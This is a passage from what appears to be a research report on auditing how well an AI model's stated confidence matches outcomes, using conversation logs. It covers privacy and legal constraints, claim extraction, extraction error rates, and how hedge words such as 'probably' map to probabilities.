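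These figures treat the size of each bin as known. If the sizes need protection too, the auditor can publish noisy counts of true claims and of false claims. Each claim enters only one of those counts, so ε stays at 1.

Repeating the audit weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. A person whose claims entered four quarterly audits would have a total ε of 4, and the factor would rise from 2.7 to 55. The limit of five claims per user matters for a similar reason. Urania protects single conversations, so someone who discussed the same lawsuit in 20 of them gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. They also note that differential privacy covers only what is published, so the claim records stored on a server until their deadlines need encryption, restricted access and a deletion date.

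### Letting outsiders run the audit

Outsiders may not trust totals that only the developer has computed. A secure environment lets an outside auditor run code on the data without seeing it. The auditor writes the code, tests it on artificial or public data, and sends it to the machines that hold the real data. Staff inspect the resulting tables before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, an English platform for research on health records, works this way.

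Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that is the closest published example for AI assistants. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the questions and returned only categories and counts. Its staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it, and removed or altered less than 5% in each study. Anthropic could also review the write-ups for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no say over the findings.

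The outsiders chose the questions but could not check the answers against the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also warns that a model will answer any question it is required to answer, so if an auditor asks what probability the assistant stated in each conversation, without allowing "none", the model will supply probabilities for conversations that contain no forecast.

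An auditor could test for such errors by mixing in synthetic chats with known claims and counting how many of those claims the code recovers. Tamkin and colleagues ran a similar test on almost 20,000 synthetic chats, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category. Synthetic chats are tidier than real ones, so the auditor should also check the code's output against real chats from users who have agreed to let someone read them.

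Each study in the pilot drew a new random sample from a fixed period, so none followed claims over time. Anthropic counts this among its protections and says it would revisit its privacy analysis before supporting long-term studies. An audit that returned to the same claims a year later would need that new analysis.

### The GDPR and the developers' terms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a claim record as long as the record could identify someone. Article 5 sets the two limits that matter most here. Purpose limitation means a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Storage limitation means it may keep the data in identifiable form for no longer than those purposes require.

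Neither rule forbids a one-year wait. Article 5 treats statistics and scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, and allows longer storage for them, if the company has suitable safeguards. There is a good case that an audit publishing only totals counts as statistics. If the company also used the records to retrain its assistant, it would need a separate justification. It should keep each forecast only as long as scoring requires, deleting one about Friday's strike soon after Friday and keeping only those with a one-year horizon for a year.

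Health data is subject to stricter rules. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits its use unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that permits research with safeguards. A general setting that lets a company "improve its models" is unlikely to count as explicit consent for tracking somebody's recovery. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased, except where erasure would seriously impair research. If the developer has cut the link between a record and an account, it may be unable to find the record that the user wants erased.

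Developers' own terms can be stricter than the law, and they change. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if they let it train on them, and for 30 days if they refused. Five years is long enough to learn the outcomes of most claims, but only conversations from users who agreed would be kept that long. OpenAI's standard practice in 2025 was to erase a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. A claim record that can still identify the user should be deleted with the conversation, because the user would expect deletion to remove it.

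### The ChatGPT logs in court

For several months in 2025, a US court overrode that practice. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduces their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a blanket preservation request in January 2025, but her *Order* of May 2025 required OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for their deletion or privacy laws required it. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep those it had already preserved. OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (October 2025) that it no longer had to retain conversations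 from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The publishers also obtained logs when Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. It had offered to search the logs itself and produce the relevant conversations. Wang rejected that offer, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein relied on the reduced size of the sample, the de-identification and a protective order restricting use of the logs, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains. An auditor has the same reason as the publishers to prefer a random sample to conversations the developer chose.

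Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions to de-identify the logs "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (2026). Heavy redaction would ruin a calibration audit even more easily than a copyright case, because a forecast can't be scored without its dates and places. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

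The parties have since disputed whether the sample is sound. In a July 2026 motion, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and of replacing millions of the logs they had asked for. They say this skewed the sample of 20 million, and they want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). A news search in early December 2026 found no ruling on the motion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling at the start of November.

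These orders show that a court can demand whatever a company still has, including an archive kept for an audit, but none of them gives researchers a right to see the logs. A developer that has reduced its conversations to claim records, and deleted each record once the claim was scored, would have much less to hand over.

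## Finding and extracting claims that can be checked

Once an auditor has the conversations, most of the work is discarding text. People ask assistants for things other than forecasts, such as code, recipes and poems, and a reply that contains a forecast usually also contains advice and background.

### How often people ask for predictions

Published studies give only a rough idea of how many usable claims a log contains, because they count other things. Cheng and colleagues counted users' questions and sorted the personal ones into four tasks: understanding oneself or someone else, judging whether something is right, choosing what to do, and wording a message. In each task, a user can treat the assistant as an oracle and ask for the answer ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?"), or can ask for help thinking it through ("What might make the criticism fair?").

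Most predictions fall under the oracle role "Evaluator". That role also covers moral verdicts like the one about the manager, and the published figures don't separate these from predictions. A few more fall under "Strategist", the non-oracle role for questions about options and their consequences. The typology leaves out factual questions, so it probably wouldn't count a question about interest rates. The predictions it does count are mostly about users' own lives, such as whether a relationship will improve, and public evidence could settle hardly any of them.

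The eight roles covered 18% of about 60,000 WildChat prompts that the researchers had already filtered for personal content, 38% of 8,526 prompts from ThoughtTrace, a newer collection, and 22% of the messages from the 52 donors. When a given donor asked a personal question, the odds that they requested a verdict, a decision or a finished text rose by about 40% a year. Such requests remained a roughly constant share of all messages, partly because donors asked for less ghost-writing.

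The trend in the Evaluator role is more relevant here. Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that a message belonged to this role roughly doubled each year, for both work and relationships. This may mean that demand for predictions is growing, but moral verdicts could account for the whole increase. The donors were also regular users whom the researchers had selected because they asked assistants personal questions. Nobody can extract the forecasts now, because the donors kept the text and shared only labels and timestamps.

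Factual claims are much more common. *WildClaims* found about 40 per conversation. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counted 0.92 checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations, and 0.03 per sentence in its fiction. A calibration audit can use only claims that the assistant attached some degree of confidence to, and neither study counted those.

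### Extracting the claims from one reply

In this invented example, a traveller writes on 2 March that a travel agency quoted three weeks for visas, that the application went in on 20 February and that the flight leaves on 14 March. The traveller wants to know whether the passport will be back in time, and also needs a joke for a leaving card. The assistant replies:

> If your agency is right about three weeks, the visa would be ready around 13 March. The consulate's website promises a decision "within ten working days". I think your passport will probably come back in time, maybe 80%, as long as they don't ask for more documents. If they do, it could easily arrive after your flight. For the card, you could write "By Friday I'll be on a beach and you'll be in a budget meeting." Overall, you'll very likely have your passport before you go.

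The auditor starts by flagging every sentence that might contain a claim. Flagging too many does little harm, because later steps remove the surplus. In *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions*, Prashar, Shukla and Jatowt (2025) trained models to do part of this job, picking out Wikipedia sentences about the future. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged sentences that belong) and recall (the share of relevant sentences that the detector flagged). Llama 3 scored 0.76 without training on the task and 0.93 with it. Another model had supplied the labels, so these scores partly measure agreement with that model. The researchers also made the task harder by hiding dates and phrases such as "plans to", clues that an auditor would want to keep.

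An older line of work looks for forward-looking statements in company reports. *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?* (Guo, Xu and Yang, 2023) found that small models trained on the task scored between 0.86 and 0.88, while ChatGPT scored 0.65 and GPT-4 0.57 without such training. Both models are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The detectors in both studies only classify sentences by whether they are about the future, and better models would not remove that limitation. "We expect growth" counts as forward-looking, although it gives no deadline and no measure of growth.

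They would also miss "I'm 90% sure the museum closes on Mondays", which is about the present. The auditor therefore needs a second search, for expressions of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for this, with examples ranging from "perhaps" to "I know for a fact". The prompt covers only phrases that would fit a sentence on any topic, so it would miss "as long as they don't ask for more documents".

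All six sentences of the visa reply mention something that has yet to happen, so all six are kept for the next step, which removes whatever the assistant did not itself predict. The first sentence is removed because it only works out what the agency's figure implies, and that figure is the user's premise. The second is removed because it quotes the consulate, and the fifth because it is a joke for a card. This leaves the third, fourth and sixth sentences.

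Deciding which claims to extract takes judgment. If the assistant quotes a bank's forecast and adds "I'd trust that", the forecast counts as the assistant's own claim. Role-play can also contain real claims. Someone who writes "Act as an immigration lawyer and tell me my chances" wants to know their actual chances, so the auditor should check whether the event is real and disregard the role.

The auditor then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Your passport will probably come back in time" becomes "The passport reaches the applicant before the flight on 14 March". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes a test for such rewriting. The auditor adds back all the context the rewritten claim left out, checks both versions against evidence, and sees whether the verdict changes. With the paper's own extraction method,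 the verdict changed for about one claim in eight. The rewrite "The visa comes in time" could fail this test, because the visa may be approved before the flight but the passport returned after it.

The auditor should next record each claim's condition and deadline. The third sentence of the reply applies only if the consulate asks for no more documents, and the fourth only if it asks for more. The record should show that the deadline comes from the user's message. If a claim has no deadline, the auditor should mark it as unresolvable but keep it in the count, because a later correction requires the number of such claims.

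The auditor also copies the exact expressions of confidence, which here are "probably" with "maybe 80%", "could easily", and "very likely".

The last step is to merge duplicates, so that one passport does not count twice. The third and sixth sentences are about the same event, but they differ in confidence and only one has a condition. An auditor could reasonably treat the last sentence as a loose repetition and keep the 80% with its condition (extraction A). Another could take "overall" to cover both possibilities and record an unconditional "very likely" (extraction B). If "very likely" means 90%, the squared errors are:

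| What happens | Extraction A | Extraction B |
|---|---|---|
| No request for documents, passport on time | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Request for documents, passport late | Not scored | 0.81 |

In the second case, the assistant even gets credit for a warning under extraction A, because it said the passport "could easily" arrive late and the passport did, while under extraction B the same answer counts as a badly wrong prediction.

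Rule A is more logical, because rule B makes the assistant contradict itself. If the chance is 80% without a request and lower with one, the overall chance can't be 90%. But the traveller may remember only the last sentence, and the audit is supposed to score what users took away. Either rule is acceptable if the auditor chooses it before learning the outcomes. For replies like this one, scoring both versions and publishing the difference would be better still.

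### What fact-checking methods get wrong

Most tools for splitting a reply into claims come from fact-checking. An early one, FActScore (2023), broke model-written biographies into short statements with one piece of information each and checked each one. SAFE (2024) added steps to clear up vague references and drop irrelevant statements. But Song and colleagues showed a case where SAFE split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Splitting a forecast this way in a calibration audit would count it several times.

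VeriScore extracts only checkable events and states, and skips advice, fiction and opinion. It uses up to three sentences before each sentence and one after to work out what words like "it" refer to. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. Researchers still use it. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, uses a model in three stages. The model first removes anything in a sentence that can't be checked. It then discards the sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning. Finally, it splits what remains into separate claims. In their test on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, Claimify extracted at least one claim from 94% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as containing a checkable fact, compared with 68% for VeriScore.

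Those figures don't carry over to forecasts, because the annotators' guidelines treated speculation about the future as uncheckable, so a method got credit for discarding every "could" sentence. Claimify's instructions list "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as a sentence to reject, and a report of what some economists predict as one to keep, since a fact-checker can confirm that the economists predicted it. A calibration audit needs almost the reverse, because it scores the assistant's own forecasts and ignores the economists'. Claimify also discarded a sentence about solar power "10 years from now" because the text didn't give the current year, which the timestamp in a usage log would supply.

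VeriScore has a similar bias. As *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes its definition, a claim must be verifiable using reliable sources such as Wikipedia, and nobody can use such a source on 2 March to verify whether a passport will arrive by the 14th.

An auditor could change the instructions to keep forecasts, but the step that rewrites the claims could still drop the hedge. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products that turn conversations into stored "facts" for an assistant's memory. Both turned a tentative remark into a flat assertion in every test, while a third system, which stored the original words, never did. The tests were few and used the same underlying model, but the products' task is close to an auditor's, since both tasks involve compressing a conversation into short statements for later use.

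Suppose an assistant calls 100 claims "probably" true, "probably" means 70%, and 70 of the claims come true. The assistant is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.21. If the extractor drops "probably" and the auditor treats the claims as certain, the score rises to 0.30 and the assistant looks overconfident by 30 percentage points.

The instructions can tell the model to preserve hedges. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires it to keep "the same modality/reporting verb" and checks the result against a list of 27 reporting verbs, such as "said" and "warned". That list would not catch a missing "probably". A simpler safeguard is to store the confidence expression as an exact quotation and have a program confirm that the same words appear in the reply. This catches invented and paraphrased hedges, but not hedges attached to the wrong claim.

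These methods can also drop conditions, because they aim for short, simple statements. If the extractor drops "if you pay for the express service" and the traveller doesn't pay, the audit may record a failure for a forecast that the assistant never made.

Splitting also distorts a probability that covers two events, so the auditor should keep such a claim whole. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the visa and a hotel refund will both arrive this week. If the assistant is calibrated and the events are independent and equally likely, each has about an 89% chance of happening. Scoring them as two separate claims at 80% would make the assistant look underconfident by about nine points.

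Splitting ordinary factual text into separate claims now works very well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims extracted from 15 model-written texts, mainly on biography, science and geography. All but one of the claims were faithful to the text, 97% could be understood on their own, and only three claims had been missed. The remaining difficulty is extracting the parts of a forecast that fact-checking does not require.

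### A test on *What 2026 Looks Like*

In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the development of AI. An informal test in 2025 compared a person with OpenAI's o3-mini model at finding and judging the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024.

The person listed anything in the essay that amounted to a meaningful prediction, including remarks as loose as "The hype is building". The model received the essay in chunks of up to 1,000 tokens and made two passes, the second to look for predictions it had missed. Both then scored each prediction for correctness, from 0 (clearly wrong) to 2 (clearly right), and for difficulty, from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (prescient). The model's knowledge ended in October 2023, so it scored only the predictions for 2022 and 2023.

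The person listed 33 predictions. The model listed 29, and the person accepted 23 of them as valid, a precision of 79%. Two of the 23 were missing from the person's own list, including one that contained the words "I predict". The model therefore found about 21 of the person's 33 predictions, a recall of 64%, or somewhat more if some of its entries combined several predictions.

The model repeatedly combined predictions. It also invented dates, turning a passage about Taiwan in the 2024 chapter into a prediction for 2030. The predictions it missed included one that AIs would not cleverly deceive people and another that a technique would do impressive things but not yet work reliably on most tasks. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the model was more likely to overlook negative and qualified statements.

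The model was much worse at judging outcomes. Its correctness scores differed from the person's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The person had given most of the 2022 and 2023 predictions full marks, so a model that marked everything "clearly right" would have been off by about 0.47. The model had no web search, and it scored the prediction for 2030 although the outcome was not yet known.

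The person's scores are also a weak standard. The person scored the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and nobody else scored them independently. Current models are far more capable than o3-mini and can search the web, so the error rates are a poor guide to what an auditor would find today, but the kinds of error are still worth checking for. The essay was also easier to process than a usage log in one respect, because it told a story without attaching a probability to each event, so there were no expressions of confidence for the model to omit.

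### Measuring what the extractor misses

An auditor has to measure these errors on the audit's own data. Usually, two people read a random sample of conversations in full, without seeing the extractor's output, and list the claims. They will need practice. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators only had to decide whether each sentence contained a checkable fact, yet their agreement in the first round was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements and practised further.

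Precision is easier to measure than recall because the auditor only has to read what the extractor produced. Measuring recall also requires searching what it rejected. Cheng and colleagues had an annotator check 100 messages that their labelling model had rejected as irrelevant, and 98 were irrelevant. A 2% error rate among rejected messages has little effect on recall when relevant messages are common, but a large effect when they are rare. If an extractor finds claims in 1,000 of 100,000 conversations and is right to reject 98% of the rest, it misses claims in 1,980 conversations, so its recall is only about a third.

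Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many predictions both readers missed. In the test on Kokotajlo's essay, the person found 33 predictions, the model found 23 valid ones, and 21 appeared on both lists. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total is 33 × 23 / 21, or about 36, one more than the 35 they found between them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. For text, the estimate is usually too low, because a prediction that is hard for one reader to spot tends to be hard for the other.

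The auditor should report recall separately for each level of confidence, because an extractor that misses hedged claims more often than confident ones changes the result. In this invented log, the assistant is overconfident at 90% and perfectly calibrated at 60%:

| Stated confidence | Claims in the log | Came true | Extractor's recall | Claims extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 800 | 90% | 900 |
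| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 30% | 300 |

Across the whole log, the assistant is overconfident by 5 points on average. Among the extracted claims, the average is 7.5 points because three-quarters of them come from the 90% group. The extracted claims therefore overstate the assistant's overconfidence by 50%.

The frequencies within each group are still correct in this example because the extractor misses true and false claims equally often. In practice, it may not miss them equally often. Suppose that half of the 60% claims are plain statements, of which 70% come true, and half carry a qualification such as "unless they ask for more documents", of which 50% come true. If an extractor finds 90% of the plain claims and 30% of the qualified ones, 65% of the claims it extracts will have come true. The assistant will look underconfident at the 60% level, even though it is perfectly calibrated there. The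 auditor can detect this only by recording the outcomes of some of the claims that the extractor missed.

To measure a recall of about 80% to within 10 points, the auditor needs around 60 hand-coded claims at each confidence level. If 2% of conversations contain a claim and the claims divide evenly among five levels, the auditor has to read about 15,000 conversations. Oversampling conversations flagged by a crude keyword search reduces this number, as long as the sample also includes some unflagged conversations.

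### From conversations to scored claims

Even a large log may produce few scored claims. The rates below are invented, and assume at most one claim per conversation.

| Stage | Share kept | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the log | | 1,000,000 |
| The assistant makes a claim with stated confidence | 2% | 20,000 |
| The extractor finds it | 70% | 14,000 |
| The event and deadline are clear | 40% | 5,600 |
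| Any condition is met | 80% | 4,480 |
| The auditor can learn the outcome | 25% | 1,120 |
| No other claim concerns the same event | 90% | about 1,000 |

That is one scored claim per thousand conversations. By comparison, Mandel and Barnes scored 39% of the judgments in the intelligence reports they studied, but those reports were written to make judgments.

A thousand claims are enough for a basic audit. If they are spread evenly over five confidence levels, each level has 200 claims, and the sampling error at 80% is about 3 points. But a thousand claims are too few to break down in much detail. If 5% of them concern health, the auditor has only 50 health claims, or ten per level.

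The total is most sensitive to the two smallest rates, which are the hardest to guess. If only 0.5% of conversations contain a claim and the auditor can learn 10% of the outcomes, a million conversations produce about 100 scored claims. A log of 250,000 conversations, the size of the one in Anthropic's pilot, would produce about 250 scored claims at the rates in the table and about 25 at these lower rates. An auditor should therefore estimate both rates on a small sample before deciding how many conversations to request.

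## Turning stated confidence into probabilities

Most claims in conversation express confidence with words such as "probably" instead of numbers. Assistants have no shared scale like the Canadian analysts', so the auditor must decide how to convert each word into a probability. The auditor could use the typical reader's interpretation, the model's own or a published scale.

The probability assigned to a word can change whether an assistant is judged well calibrated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) found that language models read "possible" as 51% on average, while older studies of people put it at 37%. *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from another human study that puts it at 30%. Suppose an assistant calls 200 events "possible" and 74 of them (37%) happen. Its estimates were accurate if "possible"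 is scored as 37%, too high if it is scored as 51%, and too low if it is scored as 30%.

| Reading of "possible" | Probability | Gap from the outcomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' average | 51% | 14 points too high | 0.253 |
| Typical reader | 37% | none | 0.233 |
| Published scale | 30% | 7 points too low | 0.238 |

The same assistant is overconfident on the first reading, calibrated on the second and underconfident on the third. The sampling error is about 3.4 points, so chance does not explain the 14-point gap.

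Stated confidence should be converted mainly into the probability a typical reader would take it to mean, because users had only the words to go on. The probability the model itself assigns to those words is more useful to a developer who wants to know why the assistant misleads people. A published scale for converting words into probabilities takes little work to apply and makes audits easier to compare, but users may not interpret the words the same way.

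*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) takes a fourth approach, defining a phrase's confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. This would be circular in an audit. If 40% of the "almost certain" claims came true, "almost certain" would mean 40%, and the assistant would count as perfectly calibrated.

### How people and models read probability words

Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 down to small open models, on eleven expressions between "impossible" and "certain". Each model rated every expression from 0 to 100 ten times, then ten more times with a short explanation. The human figures came from a 1990 review that pooled 20 studies.

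The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to assign higher probabilities than people do to the other expressions, with the largest gap for "possible". The gap was about 2.1 points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but this difference was only marginally significant, and it was not significant when the models explained their answers.

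If models assign the same probabilities to hedges when writing as when reading, users will take those hedges to mean lower probabilities than the models assigned. A patient told that side effects are "unlikely" would be too reassured. But the study tested single words outside any sentence, and some models don't use words consistently. When Petridis and colleagues had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. Always answering 50 would have been off by 25. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that the confidence a model attaches to a phrase shifts between tasks, although the ranking of phrases partly holds. "The model's own reading" of a phrase may therefore not be one fixed number.

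People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, compared with about 96% for the models. On the human figures, rewriting "unlikely to arrive on time" as "likely to arrive late" raises the implied chance of arriving on time by 15 points. This is another reason to keep the original wording in the claim record.

An auditor who uses a model to convert phrases into probabilities also risks letting the outcomes affect the conversion. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was. Seven of the ten models they tested interpreted the phrases much as people did, but the models' interpretations depended far more than people's on whether the statement was true. In an audit, a model with information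 about the outcomes might convert "probably" to 80% for claims that came true and 65% for those that did not. The assistant would then get credit for distinguishing between them, even though it used the same word for both. To prevent this, the auditor can hide the event and show the model only "X will probably happen".

Surveys also cover few phrases. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) argued that a survey of 18 expressions could not represent natural conversation, and instead trained a small model to score whole sentences. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) had three language models rate each hedge in up to 20 sentences, considering only the wording. Either method could score phrases that a survey omits, but the auditor should check a sample of the results with people who resemble the assistant's users.

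### What readers take from a whole answer

Readers respond to more than the phrase that states confidence. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' default explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy.

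Readers gave higher estimates when an answer said "I am somewhat sure" than when it said "I am not sure", and higher still when it said "I am sure". But longer explanations also raised their confidence, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Two replies with the same "probably" can therefore leave readers with different beliefs, and a table that assigns a probability to each phrase would not capture the difference. These models are old, but the length effect comes from how readers respond, so it may well persist.

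Belem and colleagues asked people what the speaker believed, which is a suitable question for auditing the assistant's claims. To audit the assistant's effect on users, it suits to ask readers what they themselves believe, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

Band and colleagues built a definition of calibration on the second question. Earlier work called a model linguistically calibrated if the confidence expressed in an answer matched the chance that it was correct. That is hard to apply to a long text with many claims. In the newer definition, a person reads the text, later faces a related question, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the resulting forecasts are calibrated. In the version that Band and colleagues measured, this means that for every probability *p*,

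Pr(the reader's top answer is correct | the reader gives it probability *p*) = *p*.

This standard was chosen because it lets readers rely on the forecasts when making decisions. Suppose a reader can either answer a question or say "I don't know" and take a fixed penalty, and answers whenever the forecast implies that answering has the better expected result. If the forecasts meet the standard, no other probability cut-off for answering would do better on average.

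An auditor could apply the definition directly by showing people the visa reply and asking them for the probability that the passport will arrive in time. The auditor would not have to assign a number to "probably", and the score would include any effect the reply's length had on readers. But the score would depend on the readers as well as the assistant, so the same replies could be calibrated for travel agents but not for first-time travellers. Readers may also use their own knowledge, which was the problem in the dispute over imputing forecasts to intelligence reports. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they knew and take the text literally. This makes the text's effect easier to isolate, but ordinary users get no such instructions.

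### Treating a phrase as a distribution

One reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%, and a table that assigns it a single value of 70% hides that difference. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) keep the spread by representing each phrase as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. They choose the parameters to match the mean and variance of survey answers. For example, if the answers for "probably" had a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 14 points, the curve would be roughly Beta(7, 3).

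The usual expected calibration error (ECE) puts each claim in one bin according to its probability, as the calibration index in the Canadian audit does, but it averages the gaps without squaring them. Wang and colleagues divide each claim among the bins. If Beta(7, 3) represents "probably" and there are ten equal bins, a "probably" claim counts as 0.23 of a claim in the 60–70% bin, 0.28 in the 70–80% bin, 0.21 in the 80–90% bin and a total of 0.28 in the other seven.

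Let *w*(*i*, *b*) be the share of claim *i* that falls in bin *b*, *m*(*i*, *b*) the average probability within that share, and *y*(*i*) the outcome, 1 or 0. For *N* claims, the calculation is:

- Observed frequency in the bin: *r*(*b*) = Σᵢ *w*(*i*, *b*) *y*(*i*) / Σᵢ *w*(*i*, *b*)
- Average probability in the bin: *g*(*b*) = Σᵢ *w*(*i*, *b*) *m*(*i*, *b*) / Σᵢ *w*(*i*, *b*)
- Calibration error: ECE = Σ_b [Σᵢ *w*(*i*, *b*) / *N*] × |*r*(*b*) − *g*(*b*)|

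If every phrase stands for a single probability, these formulas give the ordinary ECE.

An ECE calculated from distributions is not comparable with an ordinary ECE, which uses single probabilities. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims with "maybe" and 50 come true. If "maybe" is treated as exactly 50%, the ECE is zero. Suppose "maybe" is instead represented as Beta(2, 2), which is centred on 50%, and the distribution is divided into two bins at 50%. Half of each claim's weight then falls in each bin. The observed frequency is 50% in both bins, but the average probabilities are 31% and 69%, so the ECE is 0.19. Using more bins does not lower it.

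That error is real if the curve represents disagreement among readers, because someone who takes "maybe" as 31% is 19 points off, but it is misleading if every reader takes "maybe" to mean "somewhere around the middle". Surveys that ask each person for one number mostly capture disagreement, so the first reading of the curve fits them better. An auditor who publishes this ECE should also publish the ECE calculated with each phrase fixed at its mean.

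Wang and colleagues came closest to an audit when they studied 2,662 pairs of real chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the more detailed CT findings as the outcomes. The radiologists were generally underconfident when they used words such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used words such as "likely".

In tests on language models, calibration varied with the source of the phrases. GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 0.20 on science questions with phrases and curves from a survey of 123 people, and 0.11 with a set that GPT-4o had proposed. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how phrases were converted into probabilities, because the model chose from a different list of phrases each time.

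### Flat assertions, ranges and other hard cases

Some claims, such as "Your passport will be back on Thursday," have no hedge. The auditor could leave them out, count them as 100%, or use the probability readers assign them. Leaving them out would remove the most confident errors from the score. Band and colleagues count such claims as 100%, which matches their literal meaning. They support this choice with a reported correlation of 0.993 between the fixed value and people's readings, but correlation with a constant is undefined, so the figure must reflect some other kind of agreement. Readers who aren't told to take claims literally may well assign an unhedged claim a probability below 100%.

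The best choice is to count flat claims as 100% confident but report them separately, along with the share that proved true. Otherwise they would dominate the pooled result. Suppose a log has 9,000 flat claims, of which 95% are true, and 1,000 hedged claims that are overconfident by 15 points. The pooled overconfidence is only 6 points.

The simplest way to score a range such as "60 to 80%" is to use its midpoint, which is probably close to what most readers remember. The auditor could instead accept any observed frequency inside the range. This respects the assistant's stated uncertainty, but a range as wide as "10 to 90%" would almost always pass. Scoring the midpoint and recording the width avoids this problem. "At least 80%" has no useful midpoint, so the auditor can only check whether such claims come true less than 80% of the time.

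If a blanket disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under every reply, the auditor should ignore it in the main analysis. It differs from a caveat about the claim itself, such as "I can't tell how busy your consulate is". Lowering every probability by ten points because of a footer could make an overconfident assistant look calibrated, even though the footer doesn't help readers tell good claims from bad ones. The footer may still make readers more cautious, which would be a reason to count it. The auditor can test this by showing the footer to only half of the people who rate the replies.

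Several hedges often appear together, as in "I think your passport will probably come back in time, maybe 80%". The auditor should use the number, because it is the most precise. Reading "probably" as 75% and multiplying it by 80% to get 60% would be a mistake, because both expressions describe the same doubt. If there is no number, the auditor could use the most cautious hedge, which is easy to apply consistently, or ask people to rate the whole sentence. Asking people is better, because the meaning of expressions like "I think" depends heavily on context, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out.

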